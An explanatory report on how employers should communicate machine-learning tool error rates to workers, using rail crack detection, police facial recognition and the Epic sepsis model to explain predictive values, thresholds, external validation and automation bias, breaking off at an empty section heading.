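# Telling workers about machine-learning errors and assigning responsibility for the decision

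## Decision-support tools, their errors and the terms used

A decision-support tool is a machine-learning system that gives a worker a score, a flag or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the worker. Machine-learning software derives its rules from a large set of past examples, rather than having a programmer write them as in older software. Radiographers, pharmacists, railway inspectors, emergency-call screeners and police officers now work with such tools, all of which are sometimes wrong. An employer who introduces one therefore has to decide what to tell workers about its errors and who is responsible when an error leads to a wrong decision. Both choices affect how closely workers check the tool.

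Railway track inspection is a convenient example because the inspector's question is simple to state (is this rail cracked?) and railways already use machine learning to help answer it.

### From image to decision

A camera under a train photographs the rail. Software converts each image into a score, which rises the more the image resembles the cracked rails in its training examples. If the score is above a threshold that someone set in advance, the tool flags the image; otherwise it lets the image pass. An inspector then looks at the flagged image and decides whether to send a crew, ask for a closer look or dismiss the flag. Some tools also display a confidence score, the tool's estimate of how likely that output is to be right.

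The Volpe Center's *The Track Inspection and Maintenance Process* (2021), an information sheet from the US Department of Transportation's research centre, describes machine vision as computers examining data and images and alerting a human to review for defects. Network Rail, Britain's rail infrastructure manager, describes its own system in *How cutting-edge track technology is reducing delays for passengers*. Cameras under its trains capture an image every 0.8 mm, software picks out potential defects, and an inspection team in Derby checks these before local track managers are notified of confirmed defects.

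The British train operator LNER also carries such equipment, which constantly assesses the track and overhead line and reports potential damage, according to LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026). In July 2026 the company's communications director posted a picture of one of the system's mistakes. It had flagged a snake crossing the line as a rail defect, according to Railway PRO's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect*. This is a false alarm, where the tool flags a case that is sound. It did no harm, and LNER credits the same system with finding a minor fault near Retford early in 2026, which engineers repaired overnight, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată*. The opposite error is a miss, where the tool fails to flag a cracked rail and nobody knows about the error at the time.

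### Supplier, deploying organisation and worker

The supplier is the company or team that builds the tool and states its performance. The deploying organisation is the employer or public body that gives the tool to its workers. For example, the MTA (2025), which runs the New York subway, announced a pilot of TrackInspect, a system that uses smartphones mounted on subway cars to detect the sound and vibration of faulty track. Google Public Sector built the prototype, and the MTA tested it on its trains. Track inspectors walk to the places the system highlights and confirm whether anything is wrong, and their findings help train the model further.

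The supplier knows which examples went into the tool and how it did in tests, and can change the model. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes building such a tool as a long chain of human choices (which data, from which period, what to throw out as an outlier, which algorithm, how to display the result). Many of these choices go unstated, yet they can change the findings. In a study Meyer cites, 29 groups of analysts received the same football data and had to determine whether darker-skinned players get more red cards. About two thirds found a significant effect and the rest did not. Two suppliers with the same track photographs could likewise produce tools that miss different cracks.

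The deploying organisation usually cannot inspect the model's inner workings, but it knows its own track, how often cracks appear there and what repair crews have found. It decides whether to use the tool, how many inspectors check the flags, how long they have for each one and, if the supplier allows it, where to set the threshold. In Britain, two organisations may share the role. LNER carries the cameras, while Network Rail receives the alerts and maintains the track.

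The worker knows the case at hand, and perhaps that stretch of line. He or she can follow the tool, check it or override it, but cannot change how it scores the next image. The worker sees the supplier's test results only if somebody passes them on.

### Ten thousand images

In a made-up example, a railway runs a crack-finding tool over 10,000 track images, 100 of which show a crack. The tool flags 90 of those 100 images and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 495 false alarms.

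| | Rail cracked | Rail sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the image | 90 found | 495 false alarms | 585 |
| Tool passes the image | 10 misses | 9,405 correctly passed | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) defines the first four measures below, which come from medical testing. The fifth is accuracy. Each divides the number of correct outputs by a different total, so they measure different things.

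| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | found ÷ all cracked rails | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | correctly passed ÷ all sound rails | 9,405 ÷ 9,900 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | found ÷ all flagged images | 90 ÷ 585 = about 15% |
| Negative predictive value | correctly passed ÷ all unflagged images | 9,405 ÷ 9,415 = about 99.9% |
| Accuracy | (found + correctly passed) ÷ all images | 9,495 ÷ 10,000 = about 95% |

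Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the tool is right given the true state of the rail, which the inspector does not know. The inspector sees a flag and needs to know how often a flag means a crack, which is 2 times in 13. Someone who has heard only that the tool is "95% accurate" could easily assume that a flag is right 95 times in 100.

The gap arises because cracks are rare. Five per cent of a very large number of sound rails is far more than 90% of a small number of cracked ones. Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of all cases that are faulty:

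Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the railway's figures this is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15% again. Real tools show the same effect. In *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026) applied the calculation to a published algorithm that checks normal-looking heart traces for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Its sensitivity was 79% and its specificity 79.5%. If doctors ran it on 1,000 fifty-year-olds, of whom about five have the condition, 208 would test positive and four of those would have it.

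Errors are much rarer among the unflagged images. Only 10 of the 9,415 show a crack, or about one in 940. But those ten are a tenth of all the cracks on the line, and trains will keep running over them. An inspector told that the tool misses one crack in ten could judge it very differently from an inspector told that one unflagged image in 940 shows a crack, though both figures describe the same ten rails.

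Accuracy is the least informative of the five when faults are rare. A tool that never flagged anything would be right about all 9,900 sound rails and wrong about all 100 cracked ones, so its accuracy would be 99%, four points better than the tool in the example. Yet researchers in the field often report accuracy. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, lists image classifiers for rail defects with accuracies from about 80% to 99%. Some of these may be very good tools, since a test set can contain far more defects than a real line does, but accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

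A measure can also have low accuracy and still serve its purpose. Monaghan and colleagues work through a study of a prostate cancer measure in 2,162 men, where the chosen cutoff gave 489 correct positives, 1,400 false alarms, 263 correct negatives and 10 misses, an accuracy of about 35%. The researchers chose this cutoff because they wanted a negative result to be right at least 95% of the time, and it was right 96% of the time.

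The cutoff works like the railway threshold, and in the study, changing it reduced one kind of error but increased the other. At the chosen value, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 16%. A lower cutoff raised sensitivity to 99.6% but cut specificity to 3%, while a higher one raised specificity to 57% but cut sensitivity to 72%. Without a better test, no cutoff reduces both errors, so whoever sets it also decides how many misses to accept for fewer false alarms. Network Rail's *Visual Track Inspection* (2019) warns that automated visual inspection alone can generate too many reports at the sensitivity the company wants.

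A single figure can therefore leave out most of what a worker needs. Google's representative said that TrackInspect had identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors found. This is close to a sensitivity, but it treats the inspectors' findings as the truth, so defects they missed do not count against the system. The MTA's announcement did not include the number of false alarms, which an inspector needs to work out how many walks along the track will find no defect. The stated error rate is the rate that a worker hears from the employer or supplier, as opposed to the errors that the worker comes across on the job.

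### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a worker's attitude to the tool, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the worker follows, checks or overrides the tool's output. The two do not always match. For example, an inspector who has little trust in the tool may still accept whatever it passes because the shift leaves no time to check. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with the help of AI, and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on the advice at the right moments. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, which limits how well the evidence applies to experienced staff, such as those in a railway or a hospital.

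Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong. The inspector sends a crew to one of the 495 sound rails because the tool flagged it, or ignores a rail with one of the ten missed cracks because the tool did not flag it. Under-reliance means rejecting the tool when it is right, for example by dismissing one of the 90 real cracks as another false alarm, which is an easy mistake to make when eleven of every thirteen flags are false.

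Counting how often a worker and a tool agree does not distinguish good reliance from bad. An inspector who copied the tool on every image would be right 9,495 times and would over-rely on it in the other 505 cases. An employer would like a worker's reliance on the tool to match the tool's reliability, a match that researchers call calibration. The term also applies to the tool's confidence scores. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Haverkamp and colleagues note that a model can distinguish sick people from healthy people very well and still produce probabilities that are systematically too high or too low.

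Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, and lack of time is another.

The worry that automation leaves operators out of practice is older than machine learning. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial processes, argued that designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the parts they could not automate, plus the tiring task of watching the machine. The operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the machine fails, which happens rarely and often in hard cases, and so needs more training than before. The same could happen to a track inspector who spends years confirming flags and seldom has to find a crack unaided.

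In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and other psychologists studied automation bias among pilots. Researchers distinguished errors of commission, where people act on a wrong instruction from the machine, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Sending a crew to a sound rail when the tool wrongly reports a defect is an error of commission, while missing a cracked rail because the tool did not flag it is an error of omission. Researchers later studied automation bias in control rooms and hospitals as well, and experiments have measured both kinds of error.

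### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech people use these three words almost interchangeably, but they can fall on different people after the same accident.

Responsibility is the duty to do a task or make a decision properly. The inspector is responsible for looking carefully at each flagged image, and the railway is responsible for giving the inspector enough time to do so. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can respond. An inspector who dismissed a flag on a rail that later broke may have to account for that decision to a manager or an accident investigator. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for harm or be punished for it. If a train derails on that rail, a court might order the railway to compensate the passengers, whether or not it faults the inspector.

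A railway that installs such a tool knows that the tool will make errors and relies on the inspector to catch them. Meyer argues that a person can add something to the tool's output only if he or she has other information to compare with it. Some of that information comes from the photograph or a walk to the site. Inspectors also need to know how the tool tends to go wrong, which they cannot learn from a single image. For example, they cannot tell from a flagged photograph that only 15% of flags are right. Misses are even harder to notice. If the railway asks inspectors to open only flagged images, they will not see the ten missed cracks.

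So the inspector whom the railway relies on to catch the errors has to learn from the railway what those errors are. In *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections*, France, Melnik and colleagues (2021) visited three American passenger railroads and analysed how their inspections could fail. The systems they studied measure track geometry rather than detect cracks, but the division of work is similar. Their recommendations, which the railroads would carry out, include hands-on training, better communication and limits on production pressure. On the first day of use, though, the railway may have little to pass on beyond the supplier's own figure, which comes from the supplier's test images and may not hold on the railway's track.

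## Why the supplier's error rate can differ from the rate at work

Suppose the supplier of the crack-finding tool tested it honestly and found that it catches 90% of cracks and wrongly flags 5% of sound rails. Inspectors could still find that a far larger share of its flags are wrong on their line than in the test. This can happen because the tool performs worse on the line, or because a smaller share of the rails there are cracked, even if the tool performs exactly as before.

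### How common the fault is

The railway in the earlier example had 100 cracks in 10,000 images. On a better-kept line with only 10 cracks in 10,000 images, the same tool finds 9 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990 images, or about 500. The positive predictive value falls from 15% to under 2%, and an inspector must check more than 50 flags for each crack found.

Test sets often contain a disproportionate number of cracks, because a supplier needs plenty to test on. If half of 10,000 test images showed a crack, the tool would find 4,500 of them and raise 250 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags would be right. The supplier could truthfully advertise that figure, but it would be useless to an inspector on either line.

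### Where someone sets the threshold

British police forces use Cognitec's face-matching software to search for an unknown suspect's face among the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The results depended heavily on how similar two faces had to be before the software counted them as a match.

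| Threshold | Person is in the database: search misses them | Person is not in the database: search returns someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

A supplier could truthfully say that this software misses only 0.2% of people or that it makes no false matches, but the two claims are true at different thresholds. An error figure is therefore of little use unless the supplier also states the threshold.

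Users may also want a different setting from the one that looks best in a test. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs raised the threshold after a 2024 review found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The two percentages don't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold now applies, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table describes the system in use.

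An organisation also cannot copy a threshold from another tool. Facial recognition programs, for example, score faces on different scales. Essex Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The force said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat demographic groups equally, but that number came from a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

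A longer watchlist also leads to more false matches, because each extra photograph is another chance of one. In a laboratory test, the Essex software wrongly matched about one in 5,700 people when the list held 18,000 photographs, and one in 57,000 when it held 1,800.

### From the test site to the workplace

A tool can also do worse at work because conditions there differ from those in the test. For example, a railway may have older cameras than the supplier used, more tunnels, or a type of rail that was rare in the training images.

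Two independent tests have measured how well Corsight's facial recognition software, which Essex Police uses, identifies people. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested it on a standard set of images, and it identified 89% of the people on the watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford (Liberty Investigates, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). In that test, the software identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the force's threshold of 55, and false matches were extremely rare, according to Biometric Update's report of the two tests.

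The software missed about one wanted person in nine in the laboratory's test and about one in two on the street, at the same threshold. The people, the images and the surroundings all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. An independent laboratory measured the 89% figure. But Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that the US standards institute NIST held no information to support accuracy figures that the supplier, Corsight, cited.

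Performance can also change over time at a single site, because lenses get dirty, the railway lays new rail and the supplier updates the software. A test from two years ago may not show how well the tool works now.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case of a supplier's figure failing an outside test comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

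*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked Epic's model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At a threshold score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of those alerts were right, yet it still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%).

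Some of this gap comes from how the supplier and the hospital defined sepsis, so their error rates can differ even if both calculated correctly. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by the federal health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

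A model can look good just because of when its predictions are made. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time if the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay. But some of those predictions came after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, when an alert is of little use to them.

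Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital could not have known its own figure from Epic's or Michigan's.

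Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can adjust using data on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, so this time the model performed about as well as the supplier had said, or better. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. But in August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using the old one.

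The model had a good AUC, but most of its alerts were wrong. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which required a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct. The model wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But a smaller share of alerts were correct at MetroHealth (20%, compared with 26%) because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

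The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model cannot score people reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so the study excluded those who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan they made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there to about 42%.

### Averages that hide the hard cases

The crack-finding tool's 90% detection rate is an average over all cracks. Suppose 80 of the 100 cracks are on open track and 20 are in tunnels, and the tool finds 78 on open track but only 12 in tunnels. An inspector who works in tunnels and has heard "90%" would expect the tool to miss one crack in ten, but it misses four in ten there.

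The error rates of the police database search also differ between groups. At a threshold of 0.8, the National Physical Laboratory found a false-match rate of 2.7% overall, but 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian people it should have found and only 87% of the Black people.

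The overall rate also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match 34% of the time if the six combinations of ethnicity and gender were equally common. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, the rate fell to 13% with no change in the software.

### How many cracks the test included

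If only 100 images in a test of 10,000 show a crack, the claim that the tool finds 90% of cracks depends on those 100. Another 100 cracks might have given 87% or 94%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. For 90 cracks found out of 100, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, it is 88% to 92%. For the 12 out of 20 in tunnels, it is roughly 39% to 78%, which is too wide to help the tunnel inspector much.

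A tool that gets a perfect score in testing can also still miss cracks at work. If a tool misses 3% of cracks, its chance of finding 100 in a row is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So a supplier whose tool found all 100 cracks in a test cannot rule out a miss rate near 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cracks tested gives roughly the highest miss rate that a perfect score cannot rule out.

When a test finds no statistically significant difference between groups, the tool may treat them alike, or the test may have included too few people to detect a difference. In the laboratory's test, the Essex software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Cambridge researchers also found that the software identified Black people more often, and in their test the difference was significant, as Essex Police's *LFR understanding the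 results* (2026) acknowledges.

These intervals allow only for chance, not for dirty lenses or a new type of rail, so a very large test in the wrong place can give a precise error rate that is wrong for the railway.

### Misses that nobody finds

Once the tool is in use, the railway can collect its own figures, but they are likely to make the tool look more accurate than it is. Crews visit only the rails that the tool flags, so they discover false alarms but not missed cracks. If the railway knows about only the 90 cracks that the tool flagged, its records will show that the tool found 90 out of 90.

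Police cameras have the same problem. Officers usually find out when they stop the wrong person, but not when the system misses a wanted person. Corsight announced that after Essex Police resumed using its software in 2026, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence about false alarms, but it has no bearing on the Cambridge finding that the system missed half the people it was meant to find. To count misses, the force has to know who walked past the cameras, so the researchers hired actors.

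In hospitals, the alert can affect the record of who was ill. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted sepsis only where staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whom everyone missed did not count as a case. They warn that an alert may prompt staff to do both, which would make the alert look right. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect such as this less likely.

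A railway could look for missed cracks by having inspectors check a random sample of unflagged images, but the sample would have to be large. With one crack in every 940 unflagged images, a sample of 500 would probably contain none. Two quicker methods are to look mainly at images that scored just below the threshold, and to check whether the tool had flagged the cracks that crews later found by other means. Neither method gives a complete count, because some cracks score very low and others are never found.

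### The worker and the tool together

All these figures describe the tool, but the railway acts on the inspector's decision. Suppose inspectors open only the 585 flagged images from the original example, recognise 81 of the 90 real cracks and dismiss 470 of the 495 false alarms. Crews then go to 81 cracked rails and 25 sound ones. The inspectors and the tool together find 81% of the cracks, compared with 90% for the tool alone, but 76% of the crews' visits are to cracked rails, compared with 15% if they visited every flagged rail. The supplier could not have calculated the 81% or the 76% from its own test.

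If the inspectors opened every image, they might catch some of the ten cracks the tool missed. The number they caught would depend on whether people also find those cracks hard to spot, and whether they still look carefully at an image the tool has passed.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 student and qualified radiographers. Each judged three X-ray examinations, then saw a heatmap of where the AI had looked, followed by its diagnosis and confidence. The AI had done well on its test set but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study. Its feedback generally made participants more accurate, except when the AI was wrong or when students judged examinations that showed an injury or disease. So a person does not reliably correct the tool's errors, and the combined error rate depends on how often the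 tool is wrong where it is used.

Police practice also gives little reason to assume that people will catch the errors. The laboratory's test of the database search did not cover the officers who check each match. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that government inspectors later found that investigators sometimes acted on a possible match without first corroborating it. The inspectors also found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they used the technology.

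The deploying organisation should therefore measure the joint error rate of the tool and the inspector, because trains run over any defect that both miss. It should compare this with the error rate of inspectors working without the tool to find out whether the tool helps. It also needs the tool's own error rate on the organisation's track, so that it can inform inspectors and find the cause if the joint rate is poor.

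The railway can get all three by running the tool silently for a few weeks before anyone relies on it. The software scores the images while inspectors work as usual without seeing the flags, and the railway then checks both sets of results against what crews find. Afterwards, inspectors judge a similar set of images with the flags visible. The silent trial comes first because it becomes difficult once staff depend on the tool. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals were already using one to care for patients. The railway would need to repeat the measurement whenever the camera, software or threshold changes.

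### The figures for the decision at hand

An inspector needs different figures for different decisions. The table gives these figures for the line with 100 cracks in 10,000 images and for the better-kept line with 10.

| What the inspector has to decide | Figure needed | 100 cracks | 10 cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this flag worth a visit? | Share of flags that are right | 15% | under 2% |
| Is this unflagged image worth a second look? | Share of unflagged images with a crack | 1 in 940 | about 1 in 9,500 |
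| How much searching should I do without the tool? | Share of all cracks that the tool misses | 10% | 10% |

Each figure should come from the inspector's own line at the current threshold. If the tool does much worse in tunnels, a tunnel inspector needs the tunnel figure and the number of cracks it is based on. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, similarly argues that hospitals need sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold they would use, as well as the AUC.

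Overall accuracy does not help with any of the three decisions. It is 95% on both lines, because almost all the images show sound rails and the tool passes 95% of those. Yet an inspector who moved from one line to the other would see the share of correct flags fall to less than an eighth of what it was.

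## Stating the tool's overall error rate

Once the railway has error figures from its own track, it can tell inspectors about them before their first shift with the crack-finding tool. It could say that the tool is right about 95% of images, that it is wrong about 5%, or only that it sometimes makes mistakes. The first two statements contain the same information, but people tend to judge something more favourably when they hear its success rate than when they hear its failure rate, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites an experiment in which people thought a medical treatment more effective when they read of a 50% success rate than when they read of a 50% failure rate.

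An employer needs to know whether stating the tool's error rate changes what workers do, especially when the tool is wrong. A good message would lead workers to reject more of the tool's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones.

### A warning before the work starts

Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in which people played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A label above each picture gave a simulated AI's recommendation.

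Participants classified 60 samples with these recommendations. The AI was wrong about the ten samples whose cells were split 60 to 40 between the two colours and right about the other 50. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

The first experiment had 175 university students, who all read that the system offers recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing more. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations.

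The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions, one in which the AI reported disease that was not there and one in which it missed disease.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
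| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

In the first experiment, the students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than those who read no figure, but only in the second half of the trials with the AI. Those who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from either group. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but they showed only that this worked better than giving no figure, and even that result is fragile. When they also allowed for which colour counted as diseased, the difference between the three groups across all the trials with the AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068; the usual limit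 is 0.05).

The students who read no figure got worse over time, while the other two groups stayed about the same. So the message may have worked mainly by stopping people from getting used to following the AI. It did not make them reject good advice, since all three groups did equally well on the samples that the AI got right. However, most of those samples were so easy that hardly anyone got them wrong, so the experiment could not show much under-reliance.

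Afterwards, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read no figure came closest, with an average of 22%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group and 35% in the "80% correct" group. Yet the students who had read no figure had followed the AI's wrong advice most often. A person can estimate a tool's error rate well and still fail to notice when it is wrong in a particular case.

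The general warning cut errors from about 30% to about 17% in the second experiment. But the third experiment repeated the same warning and found almost no effect while people were using the AI (32% compared with 35%, which was not a significant difference). An employer that has no reliable figure to give may therefore not be able to rely on a general warning instead.

Another group in the third experiment read the warning but worked without the AI, and they misclassified only 4% of these samples. People who had both the AI and the warning made eight times as many errors. The AI did help with the mirror-image samples, where the other colour was slightly more common. People working alone got 13% of those wrong, compared with 3% to 5% for people with the AI. Averaged over all 60 samples, people still did better without the AI, with an error rate of about 3% compared with about 6% in both groups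 that had it, whichever message they read.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was turned off, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

These results may be modest partly because neither message specified where the errors were. The AI was reliable for five kinds of sample and always wrong about the sixth, but "20% wrong" suggests that any recommendation has a one in five chance of being wrong. The crack-finding tool's overall miss rate also doesn't show that the tool is weak in tunnels.

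Other studies cited by Vicente and Matute also had mixed results. Participants studied by Vered and colleagues followed wrong advice even after reading about the AI's limitations and likely sources of error. Kupfer and colleagues warned people about errors, but the warning did not clearly protect them from bad advice.

### When a stated accuracy increases reliance

The same figure has made some people more sceptical of a tool and others less sceptical. In *Communicating the Limitations of AI* (2022) and related work, Kim and Song compared how people reacted to an AI when they read "80% accuracy", "20% error rate" or no figure. According to Vicente and Matute, people who read either figure trusted the AI less, and accepted its recommendations less often, than people who read none.

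Accounts of this work differ on whether the wording mattered. Vicente and Matute report no difference between the two wordings. But in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer describe a 2020 study by Kim and Song in which people accepted more recommendations after the positive wording. In an earlier experiment by Lacson and colleagues, people looking for a target letter among other letters also used an automated aid differently when it was described as "80% correct" than when it was described as "20% incorrect".

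Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, found that stating an accuracy for the tool made people follow it more. Their 272 participants judged from details such as age, education and working hours whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while another also read beforehand that the AI's suggestions were correct 80% of the time. Everyone did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and found out after each case whether they had been right.

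The group that read "80%" had about 31% higher odds of following the AI. (Odds are the number of times people followed it divided by the number of times they did not.) The estimated rise was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, although it was not statistically significant when the AI was wrong. Scores barely changed, at 79.6% correct compared with 79.0%. So the figure made people more willing to follow the AI, but there is no sign it helped them choose when to follow it. Groups that saw a confidence score or a similar figure with each prediction did better.

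People told that the AI was "80% correct" became more cautious in one study and more compliant in another. One likely reason is that they had different expectations beforehand. Hunsicker and colleagues note that people often expect automated systems to be nearly perfect, and 80% would disappoint someone who believes that. But it could reassure someone who expected the AI to be little better than guessing.

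Another likely reason is that the studies differed in how well people could do the task alone. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people without the AI classified about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly, so they had little to gain from a tool that was right 83% of the time. In Behzad and colleagues' study, people without the AI were right only 78% of the time, about as often as the tool, which was right 80% of the time.

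The railway should therefore tell inspectors how the tool's detection rate compares with their own. If the tool finds 90% of cracks and inspectors working alone find 70%, an inspector who disagrees with the tool has reason to look again. If inspectors alone find 98%, they should give much less weight to the result when the tool flags nothing. The silent trial would give the railway the detection rate for inspectors working alone.

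*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), an early study of stated accuracy, varied both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they saw for themselves. Both affected how much people trusted the model and how often they changed their predictions to match it, and the effect of the stated figure depended on the accuracy people saw. A notice on the first day is only a starting point, because inspectors will soon have their own experience of the tool.

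Stating accuracy rates or error rates may also affect which tool managers choose. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people to act as an organisation choosing one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The most accurate system was right 95% of the time but gave no insight into how it reached its results. The most transparent one was right 75% of the time, and the third was in between in both accuracy and transparency. Half the participants read accuracy rates and the rest read error rates.

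The wording did not significantly affect which system people chose, but those who read accuracy rates gave their chosen system slightly higher ratings for competence (by 0.17 points on a five-point scale) and trust (by 0.18 points). Nobody in the study worked with the system, so these ratings do not show whether people would have followed it too often.

The researchers also told some participants that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it. These participants seemed to prefer the more accurate systems, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who failed a question about whether the instructions had asked them to feel accountable. The researchers therefore chose not to interpret the effect.

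### Separate figures for false alarms and misses

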